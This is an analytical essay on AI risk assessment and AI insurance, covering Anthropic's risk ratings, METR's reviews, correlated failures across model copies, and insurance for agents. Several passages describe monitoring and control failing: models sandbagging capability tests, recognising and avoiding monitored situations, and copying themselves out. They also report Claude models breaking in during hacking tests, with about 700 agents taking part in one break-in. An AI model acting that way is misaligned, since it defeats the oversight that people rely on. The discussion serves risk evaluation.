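The division into parts is sound, because the three kinds cover every case without overlapping. It also lets a critic object to one part and see what else would change. But multiplying "high" by "low" requires assigning numbers to the words. Suppose one reader takes "very low" as 1 in 1,000 and "low" as 1 in 100, while another takes them as 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. Both assume that "likely" prevention leaves a "low" share of the harm, that "somewhat likely" prevention leaves a third, and that unknown pervasive misalignment would cause one full catastrophe if nobody prevented it.

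| Kind of misalignment | Strict reader | Loose reader |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Unknown, pervasive | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 300 |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Total expected catastrophes | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 43 |

The totals differ by a factor of about 44 and lead to different ratings. The strict reader's total is below that reader's figure for "very low", but the loose reader's total is more than twice the loose reader's figure. Whether Anthropic's conclusion follows from its claims therefore depends on numbers it doesn't give.

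### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's risk ratings have no numbers attached. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds no strict definition that separates "very low" from "low" or "medium", and he would lean towards "medium".

Anthropic has used the same words for different levels of risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from the models of summer 2025 to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", as quoted by the Institute for Security and Technology. The main rating stayed at "very low" even though Anthropic thought the risk had risen, so a reader can't tell whether it rose by 10% or tenfold.

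In August 2026 Anthropic changed the rating to "low". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents, including break-ins by Claude models during hacking tests. Anthropic thought its claims probably still supported "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. It did not base the change on recalculating the terms and finding a larger total.

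This applies the formula for a doubtful argument in words instead of numbers. The strict reader would take the claims to mean a risk of 1 in 1,900. If the argument had a 5% chance of being wrong, and catastrophe were 20% likely in that case, the risk would rise to about 1 in 95, which the same reader would call "low". Anthropic was right to let doubt about the argument affect the rating, but outsiders can't check whether a change of one step was enough.

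Mowshowitz also points out an inconsistency. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately created misalignment as "low", and the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so the overall rating had to be at least "low" regardless of the hacking test results.

### The premise that models can't hide

Much of Anthropic's argument depends on its first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to deliberately undermine the oversight people use to evaluate and restrain them. If a model can't hide sabotage, seeing none is good evidence that there is none, but otherwise it shows very little.

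Several other claims rely on this premise:

- Anthropic infers that pervasive misalignment is unlikely partly because it saw none in earlier models. This works only if it would have seen it.
- It uses weaker versions of the same arguments for context-dependent misalignment.
- It expects to prevent most harm because a model would have to try repeatedly, and staff would catch at least one attempt.

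If monitors have an independent 10% chance of catching each attempt, a model that needs 30 attempts has a 96% chance of being caught at least once. But a model that can recognise and avoid monitored situations might never be caught. Catching a model over repeated attempts also offers no protection if its first success is irreversible, so Anthropic argues separately about threats such as a model copying itself out of the company.

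A false premise can make several lines of defence fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose experience with earlier models, tests before release and monitoring in use would each miss a dangerous form of misalignment 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three will miss it once in 1,000 times. But if there is a 2% chance that the model can evade all three, the chance of missing the danger rises to about 2.1%, roughly 21 times as high.

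Anthropic supports the premise with evidence that its models are poor at reasoning without writing it down, keeping incriminating thoughts out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and misbehaving only when it is safe to do so. This evidence is more informative than a record of good behaviour because it concerns what the models can do. However, a model with strong covert capabilities might deliberately do badly on tests of these abilities, especially if it recognised them as tests. Anthropic lists the possibility that its models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes as a limitation of its assessment, and acknowledges that many of its other claims would then fail.

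Anthropic can also miss misbehaviour for more ordinary reasons. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search missed the fourth break-in, which happened in January 2026. Staff found it only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. This weakens the claim that staff would notice a problem, although the break-in happened in a test that nobody had reviewed, not in live work under a monitor.

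### A safeguard that wasn't running

The report's section on biological weapons contains a clearer example of a wrong argument. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate models that block requests for help with such weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these classifiers did not cover contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026.

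Anthropic issued its February report during this period and rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons "very low". In August the company changed that rating to "low". An assessor who had multiplied the number of dangerous requests by the filters' failure rate would have used the wrong rate for 133 million conversations, because the filters were missing. If filters miss 1% of dangerous requests, for example, switching them off lets 100 times as many through. The missing filters don't mean that any contractor sought a weapon.

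This correction changed one of the three main ratings in the February report, by only one step on a vague scale. Three ratings are far too few to estimate how often such arguments fail, but the correction is still a reason to be sceptical of any company that puts the chance of an error in its argument well below 1%.

### Agreement for different reasons

METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in, has reviewed several of Anthropic's ratings. It has repeatedly agreed with the rating but criticised the argument for it.

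In a February report, Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small, gave respondents too few options and framed its questions badly. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

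In the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk from misalignment was low. They attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well. They thought the evidence was far from adequate to confidently rule out misalignment. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

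A rating based on a model's limited capabilities may not hold for the next model. Anthropic tests whether models can find the causes of problems its researchers had already solved. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. The test measures research skill, not the ability to do harm, but it shows how quickly one capability can improve. If capabilities stop being limited enough to justify a low rating, the rating would have to rest mainly on safeguards and good behaviour, which Jurkovic and colleagues trusted less.

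They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, which makes a favourable result much weaker evidence. Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and the methods give a rating of "low" 90% of the time when the risk is low. If they also give "low" 70% of the time when the risk is high, a "low" rating reduces the assessor's estimate only to about 8%. If they give "low" just 10% of the time when the risk is high, the estimate falls to about 1%.

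The October review was relatively brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR had much more access for its November work on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic had concluded that AI was speeding up its research by less than that.

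Readers can't settle this disagreement for themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Seeing that evidence didn't settle the matter for researchers at either organisation, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and they were unsure how to combine them.

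### Can secret evidence support a standard?

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that independent checks of this kind are premature. Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation but wrote in a personal capacity, thinks AI companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, so an auditor who declares such a claim "verified" is only offering a second opinion.

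On this view, outside investigators should spend less time checking a company's safety case and more time producing new evidence, and should publish as much of it as they can. Competitors could then copy methods that work, and scientists who gain nothing from faster AI development could challenge the conclusions. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to choose a friendly one.

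Anthropic has a serious reason for secrecy. Publishing the evidence could help competitors automate research sooner, which could increase the risk that the review was meant to measure. Cotra accepts that some secrecy is unavoidable, and notes that METR published its methods for the Hugging Face investigation but not its prompts or code. However, a company that wants a favourable rating shouldn't decide which evidence is too dangerous to publish. A regulator could decide instead, as regulators already handle confidential designs for reactors and aircraft.

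Secret evidence could still be enough for a regulator to approve one system, but it is a poor basis for a standard that applies to every company, because the others can't see what they would have to match. If an AI developer is told only that its rival's risk is "low", it doesn't learn how low the risk is or what the rival did to achieve it.

### Words or numbers?

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, had meant about a 65% chance of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Anthropic and METR may likewise both call a risk "low" and have very different probabilities in mind. By contrast, their disagreement about the pace of research is visible because Anthropic had set a numerical threshold.

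An organisation can define its words for probability, as the UN's climate panel does. For the panel, "very unlikely" means a probability of at most 10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" means at most 1%. Those bands are much too wide for a catastrophe. A model with a 9% chance of killing thousands of people would count as "very unlikely" to do so. A scale for severe harm needs separate words for 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, and it is simpler to use the numbers.

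The case against numbers is that experts estimate rare events badly. In 1977 Fischhoff, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people for the odds that their answers to factual questions were right. Answers given odds of a million to one were wrong several times in a hundred. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The shuttles flew 135 missions in all, and two, or about 1 in 68, ended in disaster.

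Experts may still disagree about a risk after discussing it at length. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists and people with excellent forecasting records spent months debating the risk of human extinction. Few people changed their minds much. The specialists' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the forecasters' was 0.38%. Nobody can score those answers yet, but the tournament also included short-term questions. The forecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to distrust low probabilities about AI, although one surprise doesn't show that either group is generally wrong.

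These failures don't justify replacing numbers with words. If NASA's managers had called the risk "very low", they would have been just as wrong, and Feynman could not have shown that they and the engineers disagreed by a factor of 1,000. In 2018 Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues also analysed more than 800,000 forecasts of political events and found that rounding them into a few verbal categories made them less accurate. Those events were far more common than catastrophes, so the study doesn't show that anyone can distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000.

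Assessors can earn some trust in their numbers by making predictions about the steps in their argument, because a step can fail much sooner than the system does. For example, before its first search for break-ins, Anthropic could have stated the probability that it would miss one. An assessor who makes 200 such predictions at 99% confidence should get about two wrong. If 20 are wrong, the chance of an error in the assessor's arguments is closer to 10% than 1%, and any limit that relies on those arguments should account for the higher error rate.

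The danger of false precision is greatest when a company publishes a single figure. It could instead publish the calculated risk, the chance that the argument is wrong, and the risk if it is wrong. In the earlier example these were 1 in a million, 1% and 1 in 100, which gave an overall risk of about 1 in 10,000. A critic who thought the argument had a 10% chance of being wrong could substitute that figure and get about 1 in 1,000.

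## Does a limit on one system bound the harm from many copies?

Suppose companies run ten million copies of the purchasing agent, and each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a serious accident in a year. The copies will cause ten serious accidents a year on average, whether or not their failures are related. But a single year can be much worse if the copies fail together.

| How the copies fail | What can happen in a year | Average accidents per year |
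|---|---|---|
| Independently | Usually 4 to 17 accidents | 10 |
| A shared fault makes one copy in 1,000 fail | A 1-in-1,000 chance of 10,000 accidents | 10 |
| Always together | A one-in-a-million chance of 10 million accidents | 10 |

If each accident costs $100,000, the average loss is $1 million a year in every row, but the worst year in the last row costs $1 trillion. All three fleets meet the same limit per copy, and no one could distinguish them by testing single copies.

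### Why copies fail together

Every copy of a model has the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. A change to the model itself therefore affects every copy, and a forged invoice that fools one copy will probably fool many others. The copies don't behave identically, because a model picks its words partly at random and each copy reads different documents, so a misread decimal point may stay a single mistake.

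In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later because many people found the model sycophantic. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), who include insurers and staff of AI companies, give this example in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents. Faults can also lie outside the model. A flaw in Salesforce's software for building agents affected every agent built with it and could have leaked customer records. Trout and colleagues estimate that three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) supply over 80% of the models that businesses build on, and that three cloud companies supply about 60% of the computing.

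Most companies building on one developer's model reportedly keep another developer's model ready as a backup. A backup helps during an outage, which everyone notices, but does little if a purchasing agent keeps paying false invoices while appearing to work normally. Copies can also influence one another, as happened in the Hugging Face break-in, where about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how often two agents fail together. In 18,000 trials, one agent did part of a task and handed its work to a second. When both agents ran on the same small model from Mistral, both failed in 90% of the trials in which either failed. When one of them ran on another company's model, the figure was 79%. If the agents had failed independently at the same rates, it would have been about 23%.

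These figures overstate shared weaknesses, because faulty work from the first agent could make the second fail too. But they are a warning against using one copy to check another. Suppose the purchasing agent misses 1% of forgeries and the company adds a second copy as a reviewer. If the copies failed independently, one forgery in 10,000 would get past both. If their failures overlapped by 90%, about 95 in 10,000 would.

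### Different companies' models make similar mistakes

Using models from several developers helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, because correct answers shared by accurate models would then count as errors.

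People's mistakes vary more than AI models' do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they move together perfectly. Among human forecasters, it is typically 0.1 to 0.3. This matters for any limit that compares agents with human buyers. If 1,000 firms replaced their buyers with agents that made half as many mistakes, average losses might drop, but many firms could fall for the same fraud in the same week.

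Letting several models vote doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for 98.4% of questions at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

Choosing dissimilar models helps reduce shared errors. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used a file-compression program to measure how much structure the text of 38 models had in common. Beyond the number expected by chance, the least similar pairs shared about half as many wrong answers as the most similar pairs.

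Comparing models two at a time can underestimate the risk that they all fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models, and all the models failed on the same 17. That rate of 5.2% is about 2.5 times the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs, although 17 cases leave a wide margin of error.

Chen also proves that knowing how often each pair of safeguards fails together isn't enough to determine how often the whole group does. Suppose three safeguards each fail half the time, and any two fail together a quarter of the time. If they are independent, all three fail together one time in eight. But those rates would be the same if there were four equally likely outcomes, three in which a different safeguard fails alone and one in which all three fail. All three would then fail together one time in four.

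These studies measure ordinary mistakes, mostly on test questions. None measures how often agents cause serious accidents together, so nobody yet knows which row of the first table best describes a real fleet.

### Limits per copy, operator, model and society

A limit can apply to one copy, or to a total at one of three levels.

| Limit on | What it covers | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| A copy | One agent | The company using it |
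| An operator | Every agent that one company runs, on any model | That company or its insurer |
| A model | Every copy in use anywhere | The developer, unless people can download the model |
| Society | All AI systems | A regulator with records from everyone |

Nagaraj and Lee treat a fleet of agents that share a model as a threat to financial stability, and ask whether the fleet's total harm can exceed what a firm will tolerate while each agent looks acceptable. It can, since 300 purchasing agents that each stay within a limit of $1 million a year could together lose their owner $300 million a year.

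A regulator could set a limit on total harm and divide it among models and their copies. Suppose it accepts 100 serious accidents a year from ten models, each with ten million copies. Equal shares would allow each model ten accidents a year, or one per million copies. If each model grew to 100 million copies, the limit would have to fall to one accident a year per ten million copies to keep the same total. If the limit stayed at one per million, the total could rise to 1,000 accidents a year.

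The tighter limit also requires more evidence under the rule of three, 30 million accident-free copy-years instead of 3 million. A fleet of 100 million copies completes 30 million copy-years in under four months, but if the copies fail together, this is closer to four months of evidence about a single system.

The choice of shares affects competition as well as safety. Equal shares would let a little-used model be far more dangerous per copy than a popular one. Shares in proportion to use would avoid this but allow the largest developer to cause the most harm. If the shares had to add up to a fixed total, existing models would have to become safer each time a new one was added, unless the regulator had kept part of the total in reserve.

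The chance that at least one model causes a catastrophe can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, however the models' failures are related. A regulator could therefore keep that chance at or below 1 in 10,000 a year by limiting each of ten models to 1 in 100,000. But this leaves out disasters to which several models contribute. If the same fraud cost each model's users $300 million in one week, the total loss across the ten models would be $3 billion, although no model had exceeded a $1 billion limit.

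### What an insurer can afford to lose

Insurers have to limit their total losses, because too many claims at once can bankrupt them. Suppose an insurer sells $50 million of cover to each of 1,000 companies, and each company has a 1% chance a year of claiming all of it. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays $500 million in an average year, and the chance of paying more than $1 billion is below 0.2%. If one fault makes every company claim, the insurer owes $50 billion. To be sure of paying every claim in that case, an insurer with $1 billion could sell only 20 such policies. Insurers call the danger of many claims from one cause accumulation risk.

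Selling more policies doesn't remove this risk. Xu and colleagues model a shared fault that strikes with probability *q* in a given period and changes the average loss on every policy. As the number of policies grows, the standard deviation of the loss per policy approaches:

√(*q* × (1 − *q*)) × (average loss with the fault − average loss without it)

If the probability of a shared fault, *q*, is 1% and the fault raises the average loss per copy from $1,000 to $100,000, the standard deviation of the average loss approaches about $9,850 as the number of copies grows. Without a shared fault, it would approach zero.

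Until recently, most insurance policies covered AI losses by default because they didn't mention AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that this worries insurers because a badly calibrated AI camera on a production line could pass a whole batch of faulty goods and produce thousands of identical claims. Insurers also have little loss history to help them price the risk.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the US, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that the broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" such AI. Jergler also quotes a lawyer who has seen more and more insurers ask state regulators to approve their use of these exclusions.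 Large insurers such as W. R. Berkley have filed their own versions, and Trout and colleagues report that regulators have approved over 80% of AI exclusion forms.

It is unclear how far the exclusions reach. The standard definition includes any machine-learning system that can create text, images or code, so it covers both a chatbot and a purchasing agent. If the agent chooses a weak bolt that later injures a customer, a court may have to decide whether the injury arose out of the AI. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty", as Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*.

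A few insurers now sell policies specifically for AI risks, including false statements by a model and leaked data, with limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues think the largest users will need 10 to 100 times that much cover. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes a start-up, Harbor, that plans to monitor all of a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk.

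For now, Trout and colleagues recommend that AI policies exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model. This protects the insurer from claims by every customer at once, but leaves customers uninsured against the failures that copies are most likely to share. The exclusion is also hard to apply because, without detailed logs, it is often impossible to tell whether the model or the customer's settings caused a loss.

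Insurers also have to decide what counts as one loss. Suppose a policy pays for losses above $100,000, up to $5 million per loss, and a single flaw leads the purchasing agent to place 200 bad orders that cost $200,000 each. If the orders count as one loss of $40 million, the insurer pays $5 million. If they count as 200 losses, it pays $20 million. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, billions of dollars in insurance payments depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers counted as one event or two.

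### Prices from activity records

Xu and colleagues propose pricing cover from records of what an agent did, not just from which model it used. Their software sorts each recorded action into a type, such as reading, paying or deleting, and scores its danger, giving the most importance to whether anyone could undo it. It turns the scores into a probability of a claim and uses the customer's assets to estimate the size of the loss. Leaving out adjustments for shared costs and uncertain blame, the expected claim is:

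probability of a claim × average payment after the deductible and maximum

Suppose a $40 million loss has a 1% chance of occurring and the insurer pays at most $5 million. The expected loss is $400,000 but the expected claim is $50,000, so the price of the insurance reflects only part of the harm.

In 25,000 simulated tasks, setting prices from activity records gave an average error of $569 per task, compared with $17,700 when charging one price per product. Xu and colleagues generated the "correct" prices with their own rules and based the dollar amounts on public incidents. Expert reviewers accepted 295 of 300 results unchanged, which supports the rules but doesn't confirm the amounts. The study included no real insurance claims, so the small error shows that the records contain the information the rules need, but not that they predict claims.

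Accurate prices also weren't enough to keep the simulated insurer solvent. In one comparison, its premiums covered its costs in only 4.5% of cases until Xu and colleagues added a charge for the worst losses. The charge raised this to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought insurance. The researchers also argue that insurers should accept only agents with a defined role and restricted permissions, because an unrestricted agent's past record is a poor guide to how it will handle its next task.

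### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Activity records can't be used to estimate the losses from a disaster unlike anything in them. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes instead that the US government describe AI disasters in detail and have insurers estimate the losses, as it already does for terrorism.

After September 11, insurers stopped covering terrorism, which halted major construction projects and grounded airlines. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a programme under which the government pays most of the losses above a certain level. Since 2017, most insurers in the programme have had to take part in a yearly exercise. The Treasury describes an attack, and each insurer works out how much it and the government would have to pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into data centres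 in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. The whole programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year.

The method suits accumulation risk because one scenario affects every insurer's policies at once. An AI version might describe a faulty update to a model that 100,000 companies use to make payments. Adding up the insurers' answers would give a total that no insurer could work out alone.

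*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts too often infer future risks only from past events, and that inventing and refining scenarios can correct this. The scenarios could suggest precautions even if the estimates of damage were poor.

An obvious objection is that an AI disaster, unlike an attack on a few buildings, could spread around the world and set off others. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit accept that this would be harder to estimate, but reply that a cyberattack or biological weapon would cause kinds of damage that insurers already have to consider, whether or not AI was involved. This is a good answer about the size of the loss, but insurers would estimate what a disaster would cost if it happened, so their estimates couldn't show whether its yearly chance was below a limit.

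Insurers are also adding more AI exclusions to their policies. If they reported only what their policies would pay, each new exclusion would lower the estimated loss without reducing the harm. An AI version of the exercise would have to include all the damage, whether or not it was insured.

### A cap on payment

A limit on payment can be far below the harm, as in US nuclear law. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped total compensation for a reactor accident at $560 million, with private insurers paying $60 million and the government the rest. The cap was 8% of the $7 billion in property damage estimated in that year's Brookhaven study, and a different cap would not have changed how far the radiation spread.

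The cap is now about $16 billion. The plant's own insurance would pay the first $500 million, and the owners of all US reactors would share the rest. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit cite a modelled attack on nuclear plants that causes more than $240 billion in losses. If a single $16 billion cap applied, victims, other insurers or taxpayers would bear more than $224 billion of that. The comparison is rough, because an attack on several plants might count as several accidents and not all the losses would be legal claims.

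A cap on payment can still affect harm indirectly. It gives a plant's owner less reason to prevent damage beyond the cap. But because every owner must contribute after an accident at any plant, each also has a financial reason to care about the others' safety. Nuclear insurers employ engineers and inspect plants themselves. If AI developers had to share the cost of accidents in the same way, a regulator could base each developer's share on how many of its copies are in use, so a developer with ten million copies would pay ten times as much as one with a million.
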